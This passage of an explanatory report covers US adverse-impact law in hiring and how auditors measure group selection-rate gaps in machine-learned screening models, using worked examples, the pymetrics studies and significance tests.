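# Employment adverse-impact testing as a way to find hidden proxies in model outputs

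## The law of adverse impact and where it stands

Adverse-impact testing checks whether members of one group pass a hiring procedure at a substantially lower rate than members of another. US courts and federal agencies developed it in the 1970s for aptitude tests, diploma requirements and similar criteria, and employers and auditors now apply it to software that scores job applicants. The tester needs to know only who applied, who passed and which groups they belong to, not how the procedure works or what its designers intended.

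This makes the method attractive for machine-learned models, which even their developers find hard to interpret. A hiring model usually has no field for race or sex, but it may well have fields for postcode, college, first name or gaps in employment. Any of these can act as a group proxy, which is an input or combination of inputs that carries information about membership in a protected group. A model can score one group lower through such proxies even if nobody intended it to. The question is whether an auditor who follows the legal steps in order would catch this.

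Lawyers sometimes use "adverse impact" and "disparate impact" interchangeably, but adverse impact is a measurement, a substantially lower selection rate for one group. Disparate impact is the legal claim that a neutral practice harms a group without adequate justification. Disparate treatment is the claim that an employer treated someone differently because of a protected trait.

### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

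Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against anyone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The same act created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to help administer the ban. The words "because of" suggest a motive, and on a narrow reading an employer who sets the same requirement for everybody does not break the law. By 1968 EEOC officials had rejected that reading and argued that a neutral criterion was also unlawful if it had a demonstrable racial effect and the employer had no convincing business reason for it.

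The Supreme Court took up the point in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass a standardised general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately disadvantaged black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to success in the job. Even the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion in which Justice Department lawyers sought to narrow the doctrine, reports that Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, kept segregated facilities until workers complained to the EEOC, and introduced a new written test the day Title VII took effect. The lower courts nevertheless found no discriminatory intent.

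The Supreme Court ruled for the workers anyway. It reasoned that Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices, not only the motives behind them, so good intentions did not excuse requirements that worked as "built-in headwinds" against a group. An employer could defend a requirement by showing that it was related to job performance.

Courts worked out the details over the next eighteen years, and in 1989 the Supreme Court made disparate-impact claims harder to prove. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most of the cannery workers were non-white and most of the workers in other jobs were white. An appeals court had accepted those percentages alone as a prima facie case, meaning enough initial evidence of disparate impact to make the employer justify itself. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that if raw imbalance were enough,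 many employers would have no practical option but to adopt racial quotas. It required plaintiffs to isolate the specific practice that produced the disparity. It also required the employer to produce only some evidence of a business justification, after which the plaintiff had to persuade the court that the justification failed.

Congress reversed the part about persuasion in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and left the part about specific causes in place. In doing so it wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. A claim that reaches trial now goes through three steps:

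1. The plaintiff shows that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows business necessity. In the words of the statute, the practice must be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that serves the employer's purpose as well with a smaller disparity.

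Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity", and much of the present dispute is about how strict a standard those terms set. Age discrimination falls under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that the Act also allows disparate-impact claims.

### What the Uniform Guidelines added

The three steps establish who has to prove what in court, but not how an employer should measure a disparity or show that a test is related to the job. The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Labor and Justice Departments had already addressed both in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which they issued in 1978. Under the Guidelines, an employer discriminates if it uses a selection procedure with an adverse impact on any race, sex or ethnic group, unless it has validated the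 procedure. Validation means providing evidence that the procedure measures or predicts job performance, and the agencies accepted several kinds of evidence.

To measure adverse impact, an auditor starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom a procedure passes, recommends or hires. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs, and a screening step passes 100 of the men and 36 of the women. The men's selection rate is 100/200, or 50%, and the women's is 36/100, or 36%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, here 0.36/0.50 = 0.72. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The screening step fails. (The rule has well-known statistical faults, particularly with small numbers of applicants.)

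The arithmetic is the same for a learned model, but the screening step has more parts. Developers train the model on records of past applicants or employees. Each record contains inputs, such as years of experience or the words of a résumé, and a label, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict, such as a supervisor's rating. Training produces a formula that turns a new applicant's inputs into a score. The employer then picks a cut-off, say 70 out of 100, and interviews everyone who scores at or above it. In the warehouse example, 36 of the 100 women scored 70 or more. An auditor can compute the ratio of 0.72 without knowing which inputs went into the scores, but can't identify those inputs from the ratio.

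Under the Guidelines, an employer does not have to validate a procedure that shows no adverse impact, so a model that uses hidden proxies but shows no such impact may never be examined for what it is really measuring. The agencies also required employers to keep records that show a procedure's impact by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, no one can compute the selection rates. DirectEmployers (2026) reported the EEOC's estimate that the record-keeping rules cover 887,869 employers and about 1.85 billion job applications a year, and take roughly 15.4 million hours to comply with.

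Employers complained, with some reason, about the burden of validation. The Office of Legal Counsel counted between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for a single validation study, depending on the type. But according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), courts had long treated the Guidelines' method as the accepted way to prove business necessity, and an employer that followed it had a safe harbour.

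### Harmful effects or hidden intent

The Court in *Griggs* treated adverse-impact testing as a way to detect harmful effects. Under that reading, a requirement is wrong if it shuts a group out and has no good connection with the job, whatever anyone intended. The Justice Department adopted a different reading on 9 June 2026, treating the test as a way to detect probable intent. Under this reading, a disparity is useful evidence because employers who discriminate on purpose seldom admit it, but liability should follow only where that evidence is strong.

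The Justice Department's lawyers were answering a request from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, who had asked whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency applied them. Their answer was no. The argument begins with *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an examination for promotion, and white firefighters did better than the rest. Facing the prospect of a disparate-impact suit if it used the results, the department threw them out. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the department had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have been liable. (The same holding limits what an employer may do to repair a model with a poor impact ratio.)

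The majority in *Ricci* stopped there, but Justice Scalia, writing alone, said that disparate-impact law puts a "racial thumb on the scales" and might survive constitutional challenge only as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" deliberate discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel built on that concurrence. It argued that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability for statistical disparities alone will start making decisions by race to avoid them. Because the Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, the office reasoned, the government also may not pressure private employers into doing so.

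The Office relied on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision on section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Congress had written that section to prohibit certain discriminatory results, but the Supreme Court read it as imposing liability only where the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office proposed to read Title VII the same way, on the principle that lawyers should prefer an interpretation that keeps a statute constitutional.

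Three corrections to the EEOC's approach follow from this. First, to establish business necessity, an employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. Second, plaintiffs must allege facts at the outset showing, and later prove, that the challenged practice caused the disparity, rather than some outside factor or another of the employer's practices. Third, plaintiffs must bring specific evidence of another practice that would cause less disparity and work equally well, including on cost. Where its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer's judgement stands. The Office concluded that the Guidelines' validation requirements are unlawful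 because they demand far more than this. It left age discrimination aside and accepted that statistics can still be one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

On 1 July a group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They pointed out that since 1964 Title VII has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, language that does not mention motive. They also noted that no other justice joined Scalia's concurrence, that the *Ricci* majority had already resolved the supposed conflict between the two kinds of claim, and that *Callais* was about race-based redistricting, a very different setting from hiring. Finally, they objected that the Office had produced no evidence for its central factual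 premise, that disparate-impact law in its usual form pushes employers into race-based decisions.

The Office's argument is probably weakest on *Griggs* itself. The trial court there found no discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court imposed liability anyway. The Office responds that the finding was doubtful given Duke Power's conduct, and that there was a plain and serious risk of intentional discrimination. It also cites the Court's reference to Aesop's fable of the stork and the fox, in which the host knowingly offers milk in a vessel the guest cannot drink from. The Office may be right about Duke Power, but the Court did not decide the case on that ground. The presumption that hiring tests are job-related also fits poorly with the 1991 Act, in which Congress put the burden of demonstrating job-relatedness on the employer.

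The worry about incentives is harder to dismiss. New Haven did discard an exam because of the race of the people who passed it, and an employer with an impact ratio of 0.72 and a fear of being sued could well be tempted to do the same. One case is not enough to show how often this happens.

The choice between the two views matters more for learned models than it did for paper tests. A model trained on old supervisor ratings might give lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes, most of whom are black, without anyone having planned it. On the *Griggs* view, this is the kind of model the test exists to find, and the employer has to justify it. The Justice Department's view treats the gap as evidence of a discriminatory purpose, which nobody here had. The employer could reply that the model predicts ratings better than guesswork does, which would probably be enough to make it "helpful".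 The plaintiff would then need an alternative model that demonstrably works as well and costs no more. Even the Office would find it suspicious if the employer refused such an alternative. The former EEOC leaders had this kind of case in mind when they called disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated hiring and warned that the opinion would give employers latitude to use AI screening tools without validating them.

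An auditor computes the same impact ratio on either view. The disagreement is over what the employer has to do after a bad one.

### The position in December 2026

As Husch Blackwell noted, a memorandum like the June opinion does not amend Title VII, override Supreme Court precedent or bind federal courts. The opinion does guide the executive branch, and the Justice Department presented it as a step in carrying out Executive Order 14281, in which President Trump rejected disparate-impact liability. Since then, federal agencies have been dismantling the administrative framework that supports the doctrine.

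The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the rules for federal hiring, was the first agency to act on the Guidelines. It issued an interim final rule that removes references to them from its regulations and opened a 60-day comment period. Federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures based on a sound job analysis. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the rule took effect on 31 July and has limited practical impact on private employers.

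The EEOC's own plan matters more for the Guidelines. In early July the agency announced that it would rescind them in two pieces. It listed the interpretive part, which includes the validation framework, as ready for a final rule, which it projected would be published in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The record-keeping part was only at the proposal stage and needed public comment. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) noted that the EEOC had given very little explanation, beyond the fact that the Guidelines are older than the 1991 Act. By late October the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review, which Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described as bringing it close to completion. No final rule had surfaced by early December, so the agency seems to have missed its November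 target. The Guidelines remain in force until a final rule takes effect. Even then, as the National Law Review pointed out, the EEOC's rescission would not by its own terms change how other agencies interpret them.

Federal agencies have already removed other parts of this framework. In August the Labor Department issued a final rule (Federal Register, 2026) rescinding the regulations that carried out an executive order on equal opportunity among federal contractors. The president had revoked that order in January 2025. On 29 October the EEOC announced that it was immediately withdrawing its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, which are a familiar example of a neutral criterion with unequal effects. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that on 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their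 workers each year. Lucas argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate and that the agency can still subpoena such data when it investigates. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic commissioner, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" and would make it harder to prove.

Those annual reports describe the people a company already employs. They helped investigators decide where to look, but nobody could compute a selection rate from them, because that also requires data on rejected applicants. The Guidelines' record-keeping provisions require employers to keep that data, so losing those provisions would damage adverse-impact testing more than losing any other part of the Guidelines. Kotagal made a related point at an earlier meeting when, according to Seyfarth, she listed disparate-impact analyses, validation studies and employers' self-assessments among the uses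 of demographic data.

Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, and the three steps of the 1991 Act still govern their cases. They will get less help from the federal government, since the EEOC has said it will favour disparate-treatment cases and rely on disparate impact as little as possible. But according to the National Law Review, a growing number of state and local jurisdictions require bias audits of automated hiring tools or enforce their own disparate-impact standards, so a company hiring in several states may find that its main obligations come from those laws. The Review also advised employers to keep their validation records. The business-necessity defence is in the statute and will outlast the Guidelines, and judges may well keep using the old validation principles to decide whether an employer has proved it.

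## Choosing the decisions, the applicant pool and the groups to compare

The choices an auditor makes before counting can turn a failing impact ratio into a passing one.

A hypothetical employer hiring for a single work site receives 1,500 applications, 1,000 from group A and 500 from group B. A model scores everyone, and the employer's software recommends the 400 people from group A and 150 from group B who score above a cut-off. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The model has no input for group membership, but it does have one for whether an applicant lives more than 15 miles from the site, which is true of 50 people in group A (5%) and 250 in group B (50%). Distance could therefore act as a proxy for group membership.

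### Which output counts as the decision

Software turns the model's scores into a ranking or a list of recommendations, recruiters choose people to interview, and managers hire some of them. Calculating a selection rate requires a yes or no for each person, so the auditor has to choose one of these steps to treat as the decision.

When a recommendation has a fixed cut-off, the ratio depends on where the cut-off is, even if the model and the applicants stay the same. Suppose the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and 40% of group A and 30% of group B pass, a ratio of 0.75. The two averages are then about 0.27 standard deviations apart. If the employer lowers the cut-off until 80% of group A pass, about 72% of group B pass too, and the ratio rises to 0.89. If the employer raises it until only 10% of group A pass, about 6% of group B do, and the ratio falls to 0.60.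 A ranked list has no fixed cut-off, so the auditor needs to find out how far down the list recruiters read.

This is a practical problem for vendors, whose clients use the same kind of score in different ways. The company pymetrics screened applicants with online games. It typically sorted them into three tiers, with boundaries at the 50th and 70th percentiles, and said it checked every model at both. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues examined one client's model closely in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* and found that it passed the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to 80. An employer that wanted to interview only the top 5% would need a new test at that higher cut-off.

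### Who counts as an applicant

Federal guidance from 1979 made the definition of "applicant" depend on the employer's own recruitment and selection procedures (FindLaw, *Defining an “Applicant” in the High Tech World*, 2004). This definition was vague even for paper forms. Online, people abandon applications halfway or answer a screening question that ends the process before any model processes their application. By 2004, the agencies behind the Uniform Guidelines had concluded in a Federal Register notice that Internet recruiting needed additional guidance.

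A narrow definition of the applicant pool can hide a proxy completely. Suppose the invented employer asks for an address on the first page of the form and turns away anyone who lives more than 15 miles out. That leaves 950 people in group A and 250 in group B. If the model then recommends 40% of each group, an auditor who counts only the people it scored will find a ratio of 1. Counting everyone who filled in the first page gives rates of 38% and 20%, and a ratio of 0.53. The count should therefore start at the first point where the employer can turn somebody away.

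Incomplete applications raise a similar problem. By default, pymetrics dropped players who had missed more than two games from its analyses, and Wilson and colleagues found that black players tended to have more missing data than others. The auditors concentrated on how the company filled in missing values, which made little difference to the impact ratio, and did not test the effect of dropping people altogether.

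### Testing each stage or only the final result

An employer might object that a recommendation is only one step in hiring. Suppose its managers then hire 40 people from group A and 20 from group B. That is 4% of each group's applicants, so the ratio of the hiring rates is 1, and the employer could say that the process as a whole harmed neither group.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence. Connecticut required employees who wanted to become permanent welfare supervisors to pass a written exam before it would consider anything else about them. Of the 48 candidates who identified as black, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 who identified as white (80%). The ratio of the pass rates was 0.68, even though the state had apparently set the pass mark at 65 to narrow the gap. Four black employees who had been doing the job provisionally for almost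 two years failed the exam and sued.

More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state made its promotions, using what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme (the state disputed the label). It promoted 11 of the black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the white candidates (13.5%). Over the whole process, then, black candidates were promoted at a considerably higher rate than white candidates.

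By five votes to four, the Court held that this did not excuse the exam. Title VII protects the opportunities of "any individual", and the four plaintiffs had lost theirs when they failed the exam. Promoting other black candidates did nothing for them, so the state still had to show that the exam measured skills the job required. Justice Powell argued in dissent that because the plaintiffs had used group figures to prove discrimination, the state should be free to answer with group figures, which showed no harm to the group. This is a reasonable point about proof in court, but an auditor who looks only at overall promotion figures learns nothing about the exam, where a hidden proxy would be.

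The Uniform Guidelines are more lenient than the Court's ruling. Agencies following them usually take no enforcement action over one component if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. The Court noted that this policy concerned which cases to bring and did not settle the law. The 1991 Act also focuses on individual stages, since plaintiffs can treat the whole process as one practice only if they show that its elements are inseparable.

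A model's recommendation works much like the Connecticut exam if recruiters never look at anyone below the cut-off. An auditor should therefore test each stage against the people who reached it. The invented managers hired 40 of the 400 recommended people in group A (10%) and 20 of the 150 in group B (13.3%), so their stage has a ratio of 0.75 as well, this time against group A. Both stages fail, in opposite directions, and the final result looks perfect. (Inputs inside a single model can offset each other in the same way, and stage-by-stage testing will not catch that.)

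### Pooling jobs and employers

Adding jobs together can hide a failure just as adding stages together can. Suppose the invented employer has a second site, where group B does slightly better:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First site | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Second site | 200 of 500 (40%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.89 |
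| Both sites | 600 of 1,500 (40%) | 600 of 1,500 (40%) | 1.00 |

Pooling can also produce a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the acceptance rate for both groups is 50% in one job and 10% in another. If 900 of group A's 1,000 applicants apply for the first job, but only 250 of group B's 500 do, the pooled rates are 46% and 30%, a ratio of 0.65.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that pooling concealed adverse impact in real decisions. They obtained pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications, from about 3.4 million people, to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The applicants had played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from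 that of random people in its database. The models' inputs came from the games and included no names or résumés. The company said it adjusted every model to avoid adverse impact before releasing it.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The ratio of the black rate to the white rate is 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold. The researchers then tested each position separately, and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They had enough data to do this for black applicants at 772 positions. They found adverse impact at 136 of these (17.6%), and at 82 (10.6%) after correcting for the number of tests.

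The 82 positions were popular and received 25.9% of all applications from black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of testable positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. If both groups had matched the rate of the most-selected group in these positions, another 11,513 applications from black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have been recommended. Grouping the positions by broad occupation hid nearly all of this adverse impact.

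These figures are not a count of probable violations of US law, because the researchers applied the American standard to applicants from all over the world (London is the most common city in the data) and could not judge whether the models picked good employees. They also did not see whom the employers hired, so they treated a missing recommendation as a rejection, which seems reasonable when a position attracts 2,404 applications on average.

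#### Why earlier checks came out better

Two earlier examinations of pymetrics' models had been much more favourable. The company's researchers reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for black candidates compared with white ones, across 52 models. Bommasani and colleagues attributed the difference from their own results to pooling, and the company's numbers fit that explanation. The ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, so if they followed a bell curve, roughly one model in ten would have been below 0.8. The written procedure that pymetrics gave its auditors called for testing every combination of position and location separately.

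The other examination was an outside audit, which Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published in 2021 as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The company paid for it through a grant to Northeastern University, where the auditors worked, and four of the company's employees are co-authors of the paper. As safeguards, the auditors could publish unfavourable results, received all the money before they delivered their findings, and kept their test methods secret from the company. They read the code behind seven completed models and had the full data for one. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, and the training data contained no demographic information or obvious proxies such as zip codes. The auditors also tried and failed to get a deliberately biased model past the checks.

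The audit and the later study can both be right, because they tested the models on different people. Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players, balanced to contain equal proportions of each protected group. The people who later applied for a particular job could be quite different from that group. The auditors had agreed not to examine the company's yearly checks of deployed models.

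Bommasani and colleagues do not explain why models built to pass the rule failed it in use. Part of the reason is probably that the reference group differed from the real applicants. Suppose that distance accounts for the whole gap in the invented employer's model, so that it recommends about 41% of nearby applicants and 19% of distant ones, whatever their group. In a reference group where 5% of group A and 10% of group B live far away, the ratio would be about 0.97. At the actual site, where half of group B lives far away, it is 0.75. The vendor could therefore have tested the model honestly and still released one that fails the rule there.

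One advantage of pooled records is that researchers can follow a person from one employer to the next. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than the researchers would expect if each decision were independent. Testing one position at a time would not reveal this.

### Which groups and combinations to compare

The four-fifths rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, so adding a group can change every other group's ratio. If five of the six people in a group happened to pass, that group would set a standard of 83%, which no large group is likely to meet. The pymetrics procedure avoided this by excluding any group that made up less than 2% of the data for a position.

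Testing race and sex separately can miss a gap that affects one combination of the two. For example, a model might screen 400 applicants, 100 in each of four combinations, and recommend 40 men and 50 women from racial group A, and 50 men and 34 women from racial group B. The selection rates are 45% for group A and 42% for group B, and also 45% for men and 42% for women, so both ratios are 0.93, above the usual 0.8 threshold. But the model recommends only 34% of women in group B, against 50% of the most-selected combinations, a ratio of 0.68.

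The 2021 audit excluded combinations of race and sex on the grounds that the EEOC does not treat them as protected categories. Bommasani and colleagues tested them and found that 43.8% of applications from black women and 35.4% of those from black men went to positions with adverse impact against that combination, compared with 25.9% for black applicants as a whole. Some of the increase is probably mechanical, since the highest of eight selection rates tends to be higher than the highest of four. Race seems to account for most of the pattern, because men and women of the same race had similar results, and a test by sex alone found adverse impact against women at only 17 positions.

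### Missing and inferred group data

All of these comparisons require the auditor to know which group each applicant belongs to. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Applicants' reluctance to answer probably explains only part of this, since the company told its auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, so some positions probably have no demographic data at all, which makes them impossible to test.

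When group membership is unknown for only a few people, an auditor can calculate how much they could change the result. In *Teal*, 15 candidates did not state their race, and nine of them passed. The most favourable assumption for the state is that all nine were black and the six who failed were white. The pass rates would be 61% for black candidates and 78% for white candidates, a ratio of 0.79, which still fails the four-fifths rule.

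This approach helps little when 60% of applicants don't state their group. Suppose only 400 people in group A and 200 in group B state theirs, and the model recommends 40% and 30% of them, as before. Depending on how the other 900 applicants divide between the groups, group B's recommendation rate could be from about an eighth of group A's to more than four times as high. To get a usable answer, the auditor has to assume that the people who stated their group resemble those who did not.

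Bommasani and colleagues expect that missing data made them underestimate the total amount of adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants who didn't report their race and could not test positions with too few answers. They are probably right about the total, but the true share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.6%.

Some auditors infer missing race data from surname and address. A common method, Bayesian improved surname geocoding, starts with census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race, then adjusts them for the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood to give a probability for each group. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so estimates for these groups often depend heavily on the address.

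Random mistakes in assigning people to groups would mix the groups and make any gap look smaller. But mistakes that depend on address are correlated with the outputs of a model that also uses address. As a crude example, an auditor might assign all 300 distant applicants at the invented site to group B and all 1,200 nearby ones to group A, which is correct for 80% of people. The true ratio of the groups' rates is 0.75. If the model ignores distance and the gap has some other cause, the auditor will measure rates of 38% for group A and 32% for group B, and the model will pass with a ratio of 0.84. If distance accounts for the whole gap, the auditor will measure 41% and 19%, a ratio of 0.46.

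Even with a careful method of inferring applicants' groups, an auditor cannot measure the error from the inferred labels alone. One remedy is to ask a random sample of applicants for their group and compare their answers with the labels, separately for the people the model recommended and those it did not.

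## Measuring the gap in selection rates

The hypothetical employer's model recommends 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A (40%) and 150 of 500 from group B (30%), an impact ratio of 0.75. After checking those counts, the auditor still has to determine whether the gap is large enough to matter and whether it could be due to chance. The four-fifths rule addresses only the size of the gap.

### The rule and its exceptions

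Under section 1607.4(D) of the Uniform Guidelines, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below four-fifths "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact", and a higher one generally will not. The Guidelines list exceptions in both directions.

A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. Suppose distance accounts for the invented model's whole gap, and 200 of the 250 distant people in group B hear about this and don't apply. The model would recommend about 37% of the 300 who remain. The ratio would rise to 0.94, and the employer would pass because its reputation had discouraged people from applying.

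A larger gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. If the invented employer advertised in distant towns and attracted another 250 group B applicants from them, its ratio would drop to 0.66, even though the model had not changed and more people from group B had got through.

The 80% figure has no deep justification. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced it to guidance California issued in 1972 and found no official explanation of the number. According to one account of the drafting, some of the people involved wanted 70% and others 90%. They would have preferred a proper statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff could not have run one. Federal agencies also needed something quick, since in 1978 the EEOC faced up to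 80,000 investigations a year and had to choose among them. The agencies wrote that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition".

### Where the ratio misleads

The ratio is unstable when there are few applicants. Suppose another employer recommends 8 of 20 applicants from group A and 3 of 10 from group B. The rates are again 40% and 30%, with a ratio of 0.75, but one more recommendation from group B would raise it to 1. Even if every applicant had a 40% chance of being recommended, an employer with this many applicants would fail the rule, against one group or the other, about six times in ten. With 1,000 and 500 applicants, that would happen about once in a thousand.

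The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* compares an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75, and the second passes with 0.81. Yet for every 1,000 black applicants, the first hires 5 fewer than it would at the white rate, and the second hires 170 fewer.

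The result also depends on which outcome is counted. The invented model rejects 60% of group A and 70% of group B. Dividing the lower rejection rate by the higher gives 60/70, or 0.86, so the model passes the rule when rejections are counted, even though it fails when selections are. The Guidelines use selection rates, which is clear enough for ordinary hiring, but it is less clear what "selection" means when an employer is choosing whom to fire or screen out. Bobko and Roth (2004), in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, granted that the rule has intuitive appeal but found many ambiguities in its definition and use.

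In the First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals case about drug tests for police officers, the judges described a hypothetical department that fires 90 of its 500 black officers and none of its 1,200 white officers. The department passes the four-fifths rule because it keeps 82% of its black officers and 100% of its white officers. It would fail if an auditor compared firing rates instead, but so would a department that fired a single black officer and no white ones.

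The four-fifths rule is weak at testing filters that remove only a few people. A filter could pass everyone in group A and reject a fifth of group B, perhaps because of a single proxy, without breaking the rule.

### Testing whether a gap could be luck

A model with a fixed cut-off gives the same applicant the same result every time, but a gap in selection rates can still arise by chance because the rates depend on who happened to apply. Another month's applicants would have produced somewhat different rates, so the auditor wants to know whether the gap is larger than this variation would usually produce.

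The usual method is the pooled two-proportion z-test. It starts from the assumption that both groups have the same underlying chance of selection, and estimates that chance by combining them:

z = (rate A − rate B) / √[ p × (1 − p) × (1/nA + 1/nB) ]

Here p is the share of all applicants the model selected, and nA and nB are the numbers of applicants in each group. The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. For the invented employer, p is 550/1,500, or 0.367. The standard error is √[0.367 × 0.633 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)], or 0.0264. The gap is 0.10, so z is 0.10/0.0264, or about 3.79.

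If the groups had equal chances, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about once in 6,600 tries. That probability, 0.00015, is the p-value, which is often misread as the probability that the gap is due to chance. Social scientists usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z of 1.96, and most federal courts use the same threshold. Courts tend to call the units of z "standard deviations", so a lawyer would say that the invented employer's disparity was 3.79 standard deviations.

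The test assumes that the results are independent. If one person applies for six jobs and gets six similar scores, those scores are not independent, so repeat applicants can make z larger than it should be.

#### Fisher's exact test for small numbers

The z-test relies on a bell-curve approximation that becomes poor when the counts are small. A common guideline is to switch to Fisher's exact test if, assuming equal selection rates, the expected count in any of the four cells (selected and rejected, in each group) is below five.

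Suppose an employer picks 7 of 10 applicants from group A and 2 of 10 from group B. With equal rates, it would have picked 4.5 from each. The z-test gives 2.25 and a p-value of about 0.025, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Fisher's test holds the totals fixed and counts the possible selections. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine people out of 20. In 5,860 of them group B gets two places or fewer, and in another 5,860 group A does. The p-value is therefore 11,720/167,960, or 0.07, which is above the threshold. For the employer that recommended 8 of 20 and 3 of 10, Fisher's p-value is 0.70, so the difference is not significant.

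#### Low power

A test can fail to find a significant gap even when one exists. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real gap. Suppose a model's true selection rates are 40% and 30%. With 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, the z-test will find a significant difference about 97% of the time. With 200 and 100 applicants, it will do so only about 39% of the time. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap needs roughly 540 applicants from group A and 270 from group B.

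Many jobs don't attract that many applicants. A proxy strong enough to produce the invented employer's gap could therefore operate in dozens of jobs with fewer applicants without producing a significant result in most of them. One remedy is the Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the groups within each job and combines the differences in a single test. This avoids the false gaps that come from adding up raw counts across jobs with different selection rates, but gaps in opposite directions will still cancel out.

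#### Testing many jobs

Testing many jobs produces false positives. An employer with 100 jobs and no real gap in any of them should expect about five significant results at the 0.05 level, and will almost certainly see at least one. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.0005, which corresponds to a z above about 3.48. The invented employer's result would still be significant at that threshold.

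The stricter threshold reduces statistical power. The chance of detecting a true gap of 40% against 30%, with 1,000 and 500 applicants, falls from 97% to about 62%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is instead designed to limit the share of false alarms among the jobs it flags, while allowing a few. That seems a better fit for an audit, where a flag leads someone to take a closer look. With either approach, the auditor has to count every comparison, including those for additional groups and cut-offs, and not just the ones in the report.

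#### When the numbers are very large

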